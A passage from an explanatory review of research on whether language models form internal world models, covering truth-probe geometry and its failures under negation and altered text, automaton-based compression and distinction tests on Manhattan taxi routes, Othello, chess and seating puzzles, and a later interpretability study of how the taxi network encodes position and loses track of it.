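The directions also reflected how much people disagree. In one survey, 53% of participants judged it possible to stay awake for five days, and 5% judged it possible for five years. A simple statistical model based on the directions in Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, predicted 67% and 25%. The same kind of model based on sentence probability predicted 63% and 60%, so it hardly separated the two cases. These examples were hand-picked, but the directions also fit the full datasets better than sentence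 probability did.

The evidence that language models use these directions is weaker. Adding the "inconceivable" direction led a small Gemma model to complete "Someone fed the child with a" with "smile", and in general the steered text became more surprising in the expected order, from improbable to inconceivable. However, some of the outputs were garbled, and the steered text was compared only with unsteered text. A random push of the same size might also make text more surprising.

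### How to build a truth probe

True and false sentences can have the same length, grammar and topic, so truth is a good test of whether probes find more than wording. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) wrote simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", trying to keep everything except truth the same. They swapped activations between true and false statements and found that the influential ones included those at the full stop, where the model seems to gather information about the whole sentence.

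Their probe is simple. They run every statement through the model and record the residual stream at the full stop in one of the middle layers. Let **μ**₊ be the average for the true statements and **μ**₋ the average for the false ones. The truth direction is

**θ** = **μ**₊ − **μ**₋.

To classify a new statement, the probe subtracts the overall average activation from the statement's activations to get **x**, then computes **θ** · **x**. It labels the statement true if the result is positive.

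The more common method, logistic regression, searches for the boundary that best separates the two groups. Because of superposition, that boundary may tilt to avoid another feature that overlaps with truth. Its direction can then classify well even though the model doesn't use it. In Llama-2-13B, shifting false statements along **θ** closed 85% of the gap between the model's answers to false and true statements, while shifting them along the logistic regression direction closed 33%. The two probes classified the statements about equally well.

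Truth probes can transfer to quite different topics. In the larger models, probes trained on number comparisons ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four") were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. Garg's baseline, a classifier that sees only the wording of the statements, supports this result. It scores 97% to 99% on the number comparisons, so a probe's accuracy on those alone proves little, but the classifier drops to chance on the Spanish words.

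Marks and Tegmark also checked whether their probes detected probable text instead of true text. Among negated translations, true statements tended to be less probable than false ones (a correlation of −0.89 between truth and text probability). Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on these statements, so the truth probes must have relied on something else. Yet steering with the "likely text" direction still closed 70% of the gap for false statements in the 13B model, perhaps because the true translations used in that test were also much more probable than the false ones. Evidently, a direction can change whether a model labels a statement true without tracking truth, so a successful edit is limited evidence of what the direction represents.

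*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation for why a network that predicts text would represent truth. True statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones, so information about whether earlier statements are true helps to predict what comes next. A one-layer transformer trained on data with this property first memorised individual facts and much later learned to separate true statements from false ones along a line.

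### Why the word "not" can reverse a probe

Critics found early on that some truth probes failed on statements containing "not". A little algebra shows how this can happen. Let *t* be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. Let *a* be +1 if the city is in the country and −1 if it is not. "Paris is in France" has *t* = +1 and *a* = +1. "Paris is not in France" has *t* = −1, but *a* is still +1. So *a* = *t* in plain statements and *a* = −*t* in negated ones.

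Suppose the activations contain both features, in directions at right angles, with strength *T* for truth and *A* for association. A probe built from plain statements alone cannot tell them apart and picks up both. Its score for any statement works out as

2*T*²*t* + 2*A*²*a*.

The probe's score for plain statements is 2(*T*² + *A*²)*t*, which always has the right sign. For negated statements it is 2(*T*² − *A*²)*t*. If association is the stronger feature (*A*² > *T*²), this score has the wrong sign, and the probe gets every negated statement wrong.

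*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports a similar result in Llama-3.1-8B. It scores probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe gets 1, guessing gets 0.5, and a probe that ranks every false statement above every true one gets 0. From layer 4 onwards, a probe trained on plain statements about cities scored nearly 1 on other plain statements. On negated statements, it scored about 0 in layers 4 to 10, then recovered in the middle layers.

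At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the direction that does not reverse accounted for about 10%. The two shares were equal by layer 12, and the second was larger in later layers. A researcher who probed only layer 7 would conclude that the model has no general representation of truth, while one who probed only a later layer would miss the reversal under negation.

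### Harder statements, odd spelling and translation

A negated statement can still be judged by recalling a fact, but Poulis and colleagues also used statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored nearly 1 on lists of that length but only 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so some of the information was present in a form the first probe could not detect. Similarly, probes trained on arithmetic problems with two operations scored below 0.65 on problems with three.

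The truth direction also depends on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement, the truth direction was nearly perpendicular to the one they found without the question. In some cases, though, the question made truth directions from different tasks more compatible. With it, a probe trained on single sums transferred perfectly to factual statements, compared with a score of 0.96 without it.

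All these experiments move a probe from one kind of statement to another. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) instead trained a new probe on each altered set of statements, so a low score could not come from using a probe trained on the original wording. They added typing errors and stray punctuation to the statements, reordered the words in the style of Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated the statements into French and Spanish. Before these changes, probes on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple statements. Scores fell as the model assigned the text a lower probability. They fell further under translation, although the model did not assign the translated text a measurably lower probability.

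Negation did not worsen the performance of these retrained probes. Haller and colleagues conclude that the trained probes, not the model's representation, caused the earlier failures.

| Change to the statements | Probe trained on the original kind | Probe trained on the changed kind |
|---|---|---|
| "Not" added, early layers (Poulis and colleagues) | AUROC near 1, then near 0 | Near 1 by the early to middle layers |
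| Lists of five cities instead of two (Poulis and colleagues) | AUROC near 1, then 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Numbers replaced by Spanish words (Marks and Tegmark) | Accuracy above 95% after the change | Not needed, since the first probe transfers |
| "Not" added (Haller and colleagues) | Not part of the test | No loss from at least 0.96 |
| Typing errors or unusual word order (Haller and colleagues) | Not part of the test | Falls as the text becomes more surprising |
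| Translation (Haller and colleagues) | Not part of the test | Falls more than the rise in surprise would predict |

### What a drop in accuracy shows

A probe that fails after a change may have been detecting something other than truth. The early-layer probes, for example, detected the association between a city and a country. Or the model may still represent truth but in a new direction. It may also have several representations of truth for different kinds of statement.

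The first step in telling these apart is to retrain the probe. If a new probe succeeds on the changed statements, the model still encodes the information, and accuracy dropped because the old probe failed to read it. Researchers can then train a single probe on both kinds of statement. When Marks and Tegmark added negated city statements to the plain ones, the probe also improved on negated translations, which it had never seen. This suggests that the statements share a feature that the first probe had mixed with another.

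A joint probe could score well on both training sets without finding a feature they share, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a single weighted sum can combine two separate features, each active for only one kind of statement. Only testing on a third kind of statement can reveal this. Garg reports that the joint probes scored 96% to 99% on negated translations, where wording alone gives 50%.

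For harder statements, the evidence leans against a single truth direction. Poulis and colleagues found no direction from simple facts that also worked for counting, and other researchers have proposed that models have a range of truth directions, some general and some confined to one type of truth. Kvinge, Coda and colleagues report something similar for arithmetic in *Probing the Limits of Mathematical World Models in LLMs*. Models stored a good deal about the numbers involved, but in representations that tended to be local. However, longer statements differ from simple ones in wording as well as length, and truth might be present in a form that no linear probe can read. All four models that Poulis and colleagues tested had fewer than 10 billion parameters, so much larger models may behave differently.

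A drop that persists after retraining, as in the experiments by Haller and colleagues, looks more like a failure of the representation. When they asked the models directly whether each statement was correct, the answers also became less reliable as the text grew stranger, so the loss was not confined to the probes.

There are two reasons for caution. First, Haller and colleagues chose the best layer using the original statements and kept it for the altered ones. The layer at which truth becomes readable varies with the task, so a model that needed a few more layers to process misspelt text would seem to have lost the information. Second, the alterations may have removed some of the information from the text itself. One wrong letter turns Iran into Iraq, and no reader could then recover the original statement with certainty.

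Garg shows how large this second effect can be, using small transformers trained to combine the results of imaginary studies, a task whose ceiling can be calculated exactly. When the data became noisier, the probe's *R*² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe recovered 78% of the available gap before the change and 82% after it, so the representation was no worse. Nobody has calculated a ceiling for misspelt or translated statements, so the size of the real loss in those cases is unknown.

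The loss also varied by model. It was steepest in the largest, Llama-3.1-70B, while in the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 the nonlinear probe's decline was too small to distinguish from zero. "Brittle" seems a fair description of some of these models on some text, but not of language models in general.

### Represented but not used

The clearest example of pretrained models failing to use what they represent is the random-walk experiment in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*. The models often failed to name a valid neighbour, even though their activations mirrored the hidden layout.

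Lepori and colleagues measured how closely activations mirror a layout without using a trained probe. One of their measures divides the sum of squared distances between the activations of neighbouring words by the same sum for all pairs of words. A four-by-four grid has 24 neighbouring pairs out of 120, so activations with no trace of the layout would give about 24/120, or 0.2. A perfect flat copy of the grid would give 24/640, or about 0.04. If anything, the activations matched the layout slightly better by this measure when the walk was in the user's message, where the models did badly, than when it was in their own reply, so a worse representation cannot explain the worse answers.

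Longer walks did not help, possibly because the layout appears only in late layers. Information that forms at one layer while the model processes a word can be used by later words only in higher layers, so information that forms near the top of the network leaves few layers for further computation. Lepori and colleagues suggest making it available to earlier layers, but they did not test this.

In their second task, models had to infer a rule such as "one step down" from examples. Simple guessing explains some of the models' apparent success. On a four-by-four grid, a model that picked any neighbour it had seen in the walk would be right 33% of the time, not far below the models' roughly 40%. The same guess cannot work for "two steps down", because those pairs never occur next to each other in the walk.

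Lepori and colleagues gave the rule task to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, leading reasoning models of 2025. Such models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which might help them avoid the problem by putting the layout into words. Some did fairly well when the words lay along a line, but accuracy collapsed on grids. The two Gemini models solved the task almost perfectly when the prompt listed the coordinates, so they could apply the rule. They could also often report that a walk came from a four-by-four or five-by-five grid, although that is much easier than knowing where each word belongs. The activations of these models are not public, so the experiment cannot show whether their internal grid was faulty or whether they had a sound one and failed to use it.

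## Testing behaviour: taxi routes and logic puzzles

Most companies keep their models' activations private, but anyone can test what the models write. Finding tests that a model without a world model would fail is difficult. Keyon Vafa, Justin Chen and colleagues proposed two such tests in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. Later papers often cite it as evidence that transformers' world models are incoherent.

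### A street with four junctions

The tests apply to any domain that a *finite automaton* can describe, which has a finite set of states, a starting state, a set of moves and a rule that gives the next state for each state and move. Some moves are illegal in some states. For example, suppose a taxi drives along a straight two-way street with four junctions, numbered 1 to 4 from west to east. The state is the taxi's current junction, the moves are E (east) and W (west), and every trip starts at junction 1.

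| Current junction | After E | After W |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | illegal |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | illegal | 3 |

A network trained on such trips sees only strings of moves, such as E, E, W, and learns to predict the next one. Let *L*(*q*) be the set of all legal continuations from state *q*, however long, and let *M*(*s*) be the set of continuations that the network accepts after a history *s*. Vafa and colleagues count the automaton as recovered if

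*M*(*s*) = *L*(*q*) for every history *s* that leads to *q*.

They prove that this holds exactly when the network accepts all the legal next moves and no illegal ones after every possible history. Earlier work on Othello and chess measured how often a network's top prediction was legal. That can be a poor approximation, because a network can be almost perfect on next moves and still capture almost nothing about the state.

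### Why legal moves are weak evidence

Vafa and colleagues use a variant of Connect-4 to show that a model can name a legal move in almost every state without any information about the board. Players drop discs into seven columns until the whole board is full, even if someone gets four in a row, so a move is illegal only if its column is full. The model picks one of the seven columns at random. If the board has 1,000 rows, each column can hold anything from 0 to 1,000 discs, so the share of states with no full column is (1000/1001)⁷, or about 99.3%. Every column is a legal move in those states, so the random choice is legal in more than 99% of states.

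The same thing happens on the small street. Junctions 2 and 3 both allow E and W, so a network that confused them would still get the next move right at either one. The difference appears only after two moves:

| Continuation | From junction 2 | From junction 3 |
|---|---|---|
| E | legal | legal |
| W | legal | legal |
| E, W | legal | legal |
| W, E | legal | legal |
| E, E | legal | illegal |
| W, W | illegal | legal |

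The Myhill–Nerode theorem guarantees that, for any two different states of an automaton with no redundant states, the automaton accepts some continuation from one state but not the other. That continuation may be long, so a good test has to check sequences of several moves.

### Compression and distinction

The *compression* test takes two histories that lead to the same state and checks whether the network accepts the same continuations after both. On the small street, the routes E, E, W, E and E, W, E, E both end at junction 3. The network scores 1 for this pair if it treats them alike, and 0 if, for example, it accepts W, W after one and rejects it after the other. The final score is an average over many pairs and states.

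The *distinction* test takes histories that lead to different states and checks that the network separates them in the right places. Let *B* be the set of shortest continuations that are legal from state *q*₁ but not from *q*₂. "Shortest" means that the two states agree until the last move. Let *B*ₘ be the corresponding set for the network, containing the shortest continuations that it accepts after history *s*₁ but not after *s*₂. Then

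recall = share of *B* that the network accepts after *s*₁ and rejects after *s*₂,

precision = share of *B*ₘ that is in fact legal from *q*₁ and illegal from *q*₂.

For junctions 2 and 3, with continuations of up to two moves, *B* contains only E, E. A network that treats the two junctions as identical accepts E, E at both, so its recall is 0. Another network might correctly reject E, E at junction 3 but also wrongly reject moving west (W) there. Its recall is 1, because it captures the one real difference. Its *B*ₘ contains W as well as E, E, and only E, E is a real difference, so its precision is 0.5.

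The compression and distinction tests each catch failures that the other misses. The random Connect-4 player treats all histories alike, so it passes every compression test but has a distinction recall of 0.

### Learning Manhattan from directions

Vafa and colleagues then applied the tests to transformers trained on routes through Manhattan. Their map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Each training sequence gives a start, a destination, the compass direction of every move and an end marker. A state consists of the current intersection and the destination.

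The researchers created three training sets and trained a separate network from scratch on each. The first contains 2.9 million routes, each the shortest path between the start and end points of a real taxi ride from early 2014. For the second, they randomly lengthened streets to imitate traffic before finding the shortest paths, which gave 31 million "noisy" shortest paths. The third contains 91 million random walks, in which every move is a random legal one.

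For new pairs of start and destination, all three networks produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time, and 97% of the shortest-path network's routes were the shortest possible. The networks did worse on the stricter tests.

| Test | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top next move is legal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Probe identifies the current intersection | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
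| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction, precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction, recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes without detours | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Valid routes, random detours at 1% of moves | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Valid routes, random detours at 10% of moves | 0.08 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, random detours at 50% of moves | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Valid routes, random detours at 75% of moves | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |

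The random-walk network had far more training data than the others, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the kind of route. But data and size cannot be the whole explanation, because the noisy-path network had 14 times as much data and about 17 times as many parameters as the shortest-path network but did no better on compression and handled detours worse. Random walks probably help because they include many legal moves that a sensible driver would never make.

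In the detour tests, the researchers replaced some of the network's moves with other legal moves, always leaving it a way to reach the destination in time. The shortest-path routes average about 38 moves. If 1% of moves are detours, about 68% of such routes (0.99³⁸) contain none. The network completed 69% of routes at that detour rate. The comparison is rough because routes vary in length, but it suggests that almost any detour made the network fail.

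The random-walk network did much better. Even when the researchers half of the time forced it to take the legal move to which it assigned the lowest probability, 93% of its routes were valid. That fell to 51% when they did so three-quarters of the time.

### Drawing the network's map

Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes to show what had gone wrong. They had the network write routes between 6,400 randomly chosen pairs of start and destination. Their algorithm placed Manhattan's intersections correctly and followed real streets for as long as it could. When a route contained a move for which no street existed, the algorithm added the street that let the rest of the route continue for longest. The resulting map had streets labelled "north-west" that ran east, and flyovers crossing other streets.

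A network with a perfect map might also produce strange streets if it occasionally wrote the wrong direction. As a control, the researchers took valid routes and changed a random direction in about 20% of them, to match the network's share of invalid routes. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors were evidently not just random.

The impossible streets might still come from the network mistaking its position rather than from errors in its map. The algorithm that draws the streets assumes that the network always tracks its position correctly. A driver with a perfect map who mistakes one junction for another will make several turns that would be correct somewhere else, and the algorithm would draw impossible streets to fit them. Random changes to single directions do not imitate this kind of error. Beckmann and colleagues later found a largely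 faithful map inside the same network.

### What a low compression score means

The compression test is strict, so a score of 0.50 does not mean that the network misunderstands half of Manhattan. For each pair of histories, Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations from the network after one history, then checked that it gave every move in them a probability above 1% after the other. A single move below that threshold failed the pair. If each continuation has 30 moves, the test checks 900 moves, and a network that fell below the threshold on one move in 1,300 would fail about half the time. When the researchers looked only one move ahead, the random-walk network scored 100%.

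The random-walk network's scores also depend heavily on the choice of threshold. In a smaller run, its compression score was 0.16 with a threshold of 10%, 0.46 with 1% and 0.79 with 0.01%. At 0.01% the network also scored 1.00 and 0.97 on distinction, so it looks much closer to a correct world model than the main results suggest. Lowering the threshold further, to 0.0001%, raised compression to 0.99 but reduced distinction recall to 0.11, because the network then accepted continuations that it should have rejected. As Vafa and colleagues point out, no setting gave a perfect score.

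The low distinction scores of the two shortest-path networks may also partly reflect their training. The networks learned which moves a driver taking the shortest route would make, and such a driver almost never makes a legal move in the wrong direction. A network with a flawless map could therefore give that move a probability below 1%, which the test counts as rejecting it. The failures with detours are harder to explain this way, because there the networks wrote moves for which no street existed.

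Later repeats show that some of the weakness came from the training. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained on the same random walks but went through the data six times, after finding that one pass was not enough. An ordinary transformer then scored 0.65 on compression, and 85% of its routes were valid with random detours at 75% of moves, up from 74% in the original study. Training the network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next move raised the compression score to 0.71 and the share of valid routes to 95%.

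In their other results, the compression score is a poor guide to how well a network handles detours. A network trained to predict several moves ahead also produced 95% valid routes with detours, although its compression score was only 0.64. Another training method gave a compression score of 0.32, half that of the ordinary transformer, but slightly more valid routes (87%). Vafa and colleagues, by contrast, had found that their three networks ranked similarly on both measures, and took this as support for their tests.

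Training a network to look further ahead can also make it merge states that it should keep apart. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with two paths, A→C→E and B→D→E. When a very simple model learned to predict two steps ahead, it also strengthened the move from A to D, which never occurred in its training data, because training pulled C and D together as states that both lead to E. In transformers trained on random graphs, predicting four steps ahead instead of one raised the similarity between activations for the same position and goal from 0.29 to 0.44, but it also raised the similarity for different positions with the same goal from 0.11 to 0.30. A higher compression score is therefore an improvement only if the model still distinguishes different states as well as before.

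### Othello openings and hostile chess

Vafa and colleagues also tested the two Othello networks from *Emergent World Representations*. For Othello, the compression test compares different openings that lead to the same board. The network trained on random games scored 0.98, and at least 96% of its games remained valid whatever the rate of detours. The network trained on championship games scored 0.00, and only 5% of its games were valid with random detours at 10% of moves.

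The score of 0.98 shows that a transformer trained only to predict moves can pass even the strict compression test. The score of 0.00 is harder to interpret because the championship network was also trained on far fewer games.

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, András Balogh and Márk Jelasity avoid the arbitrary threshold by making the network play chess against an opponent that always moves legally but tries to provoke an illegal reply. The network always plays its top prediction, so one illegal move proves that it does not always follow the rules. Their most effective opponent looks one move ahead and picks the move that leads the network to give the highest probability to an illegal reply.

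One network trained on 10 million random games lost to this opponent by making an illegal move in 97% of games. A network trained on 16 million human games did so in only about 39%, but its failure rate rose to 86% when each game began with 60 random moves. The lower rate came partly from its moves steering games back into familiar positions, so it doesn't show that human games taught the network the rules better. The detours that Vafa and colleagues used, which force the least likely legal move, were a milder test. They were about as effective as random moves against the chess networks.

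### Seating puzzles

The networks discussed so far learned only routes or games. To test general-purpose language models, Vafa and colleagues used puzzles about seating three people, A, B and C, in three seats. A state is the set of seating arrangements that fit all the statements so far. For example, "C is in seat 2" and "A is two seats away from B" each leave the same two arrangements, A–C–B and B–C–A. A model that tracks the possible arrangements coherently should therefore give the same answer to "Could A be in seat 1?" after either statement.

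| Model | Solves fully specified puzzles | Compression | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3 (70B) | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 (110B) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose statements determined a single arrangement, but scored only 0.21 on compression. The best compression score among the eight models tested was Qwen's 0.53. (Vafa and colleagues write that no model exceeded 40%, which does not match their own table.)

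Solving a puzzle requires finding the one arrangement that fits, while the compression test requires judging what is still possible when several arrangements fit. The test used five further statements for each state, and the model failed if its two answers to any statement differed. Suppose a model judges each statement correctly 84% of the time and its errors are independent. Its two answers to a given statement then agree with probability 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73, and all five pairs agree with probability 0.73⁵ ≈ 0.21. GPT-4's score is therefore consistent with either a model that usually judges the possibilities correctly but makes frequent mistakes or one with no coherent representation of the seating.

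One remedy is to give partial credit. *Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025) measures how much the legal continuations of a model's predicted chess position overlap with those of the true position. A small error about the board then lowers the score slightly instead of counting as a complete failure.

All eight models in the seating test came out between early 2023 and spring 2024, and are now several generations old. Later work with language models has mostly measured accuracy instead of compression. The best model on the reasoning puzzles in *RiddleBench* (2025), GPT-oss-120B, solved 69% of them, and all the models struggled with seating arrangements. They often placed the first few people correctly and then broke an earlier condition when placing someone else. This looks like a failure to keep track of the whole arrangement, but the puzzles were also harder than the earlier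 three-seat ones.

In *PRAGWORLD*, Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues tested whether models keep track of a conversation when a few words change. For instance, the answer to "Did Noah leave oranges in the garage?" changes from "he didn't" to "he did". GPT-3.5 answered 71% of questions about the original conversations correctly, but it got the original and every altered version right for only 43% of conversations. Vashistha and colleagues conclude that language models have brittle internal world models.

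GPT-3.5 also got 71% of the altered versions right, so the figures do not show that changing the words made the questions harder. The lower figure comes from requiring several correct answers at once. If errors were independent, it would be about 25% (0.71⁴) with only four versions of each conversation. The actual figure is higher because GPT-3.5 evidently handled some conversations consistently well and others badly. The other models tested were also small or old, so the study provides little evidence about current ones.

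### Pulleys

Everyday mechanics can't be reduced to a short list of exact states as easily as streets and seats can. Psychologists have long used pulleys to study how people imagine a machine at work. A pulley system's *mechanical advantage* is the factor by which it reduces the force needed to lift a weight. With an advantage of 2, a person pulls half as hard but must pull twice as much rope. Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLM world models are mental*, gave language models pulley diagrams written as drawing code, so the models had to work out from the text how the parts were connected.

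In the first experiment, four models estimated the mechanical advantage of pulley systems shown in 810 diagrams. The true answer was always a whole number from 1 to 5, and the models got it exactly right 23% to 26% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Their estimates did rise with the true value, mainly because they rose with the number of pulleys. Rope thickness and ceiling height, which don't matter, had no detectable effect. The models seem to have counted pulleys as a rule of thumb, which often works but fails when a pulley only changes the rope's direction. GPT-4o was the only model whose estimates still rose with the true value once the researchers took the number of pulleys and other features into account.

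The second experiment showed the models a working pulley system next to a jumble of the same parts and asked which had the greater mechanical advantage. Counting the parts could not help, because both had the same number. The models chose correctly 81% of the time on average, but their explanations were often wrong. GPT-4 justified a correct choice by saying that the system had more pulleys, although both had three.

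The third experiment replaced the jumble with a system whose parts were all connected, but in a way that transferred no force from the rope to the weight. Accuracy fell to 51%, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude 3 Opus scored 46% and GPT-4o 55%, which was just above chance at the usual level of statistical significance. Robertson and Wolff checked whether GPT-4o understood at least some of the systems by showing each pair both ways round. If it did, it should have tended to get the same pairs right whichever side the working system was on. They found no such pattern. The models could apparently distinguish a working system from a jumble of parts, but not from a plausible system that didn't work.

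We would expect that result if the models represented the rough layout but not the path of the force. But the wording of the task could also explain it. The prompt asked which system would move the block with less force and did not mention that one of them might not move it at all. A model that assumed both systems worked would find the same number of pulleys in each and have to guess. Asking directly whether pulling the rope would move the block would help show whether the models are unable to trace the force or just did not do so for this prompt. The study had no human participants for comparison, and its models date from 2023 and 2024.

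## A look inside the taxi model

Vafa and colleagues drew a map from the random-walk network's routes, and it contained impossible streets. These could come from an inaccurate map inside the network or from errors in tracking its position on an accurate one. In September 2026 Beckmann and colleagues examined the activations of the same network, which has 48 layers and a residual stream of 1,600 numbers. They found a largely accurate map of Manhattan and traced most of the errors to the network losing track of its position.

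### A direction for each intersection

They found the network's code for its position by averaging, as Marks and Tegmark did for truth. For each intersection *v*, they averaged the residual stream over many moments when the taxi was there to get **c**ᵥ, then subtracted the overall average **c̄**:

**u**ᵥ = **c**ᵥ − **c̄**.

To locate the taxi on a new ride, they looked for the intersection whose average activations were closest to the current ones. This method was correct 99.7% of the time at layer 18.

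The original study's linear probe had done about as well, so the important new evidence comes from an edit that changes the taxi's encoded position. Suppose the taxi has driven to intersection X, and its destination is one move north of X and one move east of intersection T. The next move should be north. The researchers then subtract X's direction from the activations at layer 11 and add T's, each at 1.5 times its normal strength. The list of moves still leads to X, but if the network relies on the encoded position, its next move should now be east.

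In a trial of 200 such scenes, the network did so 93% of the time, compared with 8% when the researchers used the directions of random intersections and never when they made no edit. Across all scenes, the edit worked more than half the time for 94.0% of the 4,202 intersections they could test. Directions taken from a trained probe succeeded in at most 59% of scenes, so a researcher who tried only those might have concluded that the network made limited use of its position code.

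### Streets and the direction of the goal

An intersection's direction also determines which moves the network treats as legal. When the researchers passed each direction through the network's output layer and counted every move above 1% probability as legal, they recovered the exact set of legal moves for 99.4% of intersections. A table listing the legal moves at each intersection could hold this information, but a street map must also record where each move leads.

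To test whether the network encodes the streets, the researchers gave it an artificial ride made of average activations, added the activation direction for one intersection and then fed in a move, such as east. If it does encode them, the activation direction for the next intersection to the east should strengthen most. The correct intersection ranked first among 4,516 candidates for 76.6% of the 8,934 streets tested, and in the top five for 93.3%. In a separate test, probes that read ordinary rides identified the next intersection 89.2% of the time, even when the taxi was at an intersection that the researchers had left out of the probes' training.

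The network also updates the taxi's position at each step instead of recomputing it from the full list of moves. On rides of 27 to 34 moves, the researchers could read the current intersection from the network with 99.8% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 14.8% when they erased the encoded positions from all earlier steps, but only to 91.7% when they kept the latest six. Erasing the earlier moves themselves made almost no difference.

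Choosing among legal moves requires a sense of where the destination lies. The researchers sorted moments from many rides into 16 groups by the compass bearing of the destination. With θᵢ as the bearing of group *i* and **m**ᵢ as its average activations, they built two axes:

**a** = Σ cos(θᵢ) **m**ᵢ and **b** = Σ sin(θᵢ) **m**ᵢ.

The activations' coordinates on these axes give an angle, which Beckmann and colleagues call the *goal compass*. Its median error was 18.1 degrees. Setting the angle by hand sent the taxi in the chosen direction for the next 12 moves. When they removed the compass, over 99% of moves remained legal, but the taxi reached only 23% of destinations 18 to 32 moves away, down from 94%.

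The encoded position thus favours legal moves, and the compass favours those that lead towards the goal. Neither mechanism compares whole routes in advance, unlike the navigation program with a map of a small town in the earlier example.

### How the taxi gets lost

The overlap between the 4,516 intersection directions usually does little harm. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) explains that networks can learn thresholds that suppress small false signals, but the thresholds work only while total interference stays within limits.

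Let *s* be the strength of the activations along the true intersection's direction, and *c* the cosine similarity between that direction and a wrong intersection's. The wrong intersection then has a strength of *sc* plus whatever noise *n* happens to lie along its direction. It overtakes the true one when

*n* > *s*(1 − *c*).

When the position signal is weaker, less noise is therefore enough to make the network confuse two similar intersections, and it can also confuse intersections that have little in common. The table shows the formula's results for median values from the network's slips. "Full strength" is 509, the level to which the researchers restored weak signals in one of their repairs.

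| Typical case | Signal strength | Similarity to wrong intersection | Legal moves in common | Noise needed | Noise needed at full strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip followed by a legal move | 360 | 0.65 | 100% | 126 | 178 |
| Illegal move, similar intersection | 244 | 0.38 | 33% | 151 | 316 |
| Illegal move, unrelated intersection | 171 | 0.08 | 0% | 157 | 468 |

The signal becomes especially weak when the taxi has already made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such moments make up only 0.1% of ordinary rides, because these typically start nine moves from the destination. In the rides used to produce the map of impossible streets, the typical starting distance was 32 moves. Such moments made up 5.4% of those rides but accounted for 57.4% of the illegal moves. A faulty map alone would not explain why errors depend so much on the stage of the ride.

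When the researchers changed only the destination, from a near one to a far one, the position signal weakened in 87% of cases. They suspect that the network learned this adjustment, but do not know its purpose. The signal is also weaker on unlikely routes and at intersections whose directions overlap with many others, and noise grows with the length of the ride.

Interference from superposition explains some of the illegal moves, but the weakening of the position signal is at least as important. In about a quarter of these moves, the signal for a similar intersection had become stronger than the signal for the true one. In another quarter, the true intersection's signal was still the strongest, but weaker signals from others made an illegal move likely. In 29%, the true intersection's signal had become so weak that the signal for an almost unrelated intersection was stronger, which overlap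 between the two directions cannot explain. A further 16% occurred when a signal to stop had become active far from the goal and the position code was unusually noisy.

Edits support this account. Removing the noise from the position code reduced the probability of illegal moves by 63% to 90%, depending on the kind of failure. Weakening the signal and adding noise also caused illegal moves in healthy states.

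### Why most slips do little harm

Most slips don't lead to an illegal move, because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions. Beckmann and colleagues call this *affordance packing*. They sorted the intersections into 104 groups by their legal moves, and 91% of the directions were closer to their own group's average than to any other group's.

On the four-junction street from the previous section, junctions 2 and 3 both allow east and west. If the taxi is at 2 but the code for 3 is strongest, either move is still legal. If the taxi is at 4, the same error can send it east off the end of the street. Packing the codes for 2 and 3 close together makes the network more likely to confuse 3 with 2, which is harmless, than with 4. The network can then use its record of earlier positions to recover the taxi's correct position, and it did so within five moves after 68%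 of errors.

The network may have originally grouped intersections by their legal moves because this is a quick way to predict the next move, rather than because it protects against errors. The researchers followed a smaller network through 300,000 training steps. By step 3,000, it encoded the exact set of legal moves for 98% of intersections, but the researchers could reliably identify the taxi's position at only 22%. The network seems to have learned to distinguish intersections within each group later.

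### What the compression test measured

Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes, each pair ending at the same intersection. The network's activations encoded the correct intersection after both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the compression test. A low compression score therefore does not necessarily mean that the network fails to recognise that two routes lead to the same place.

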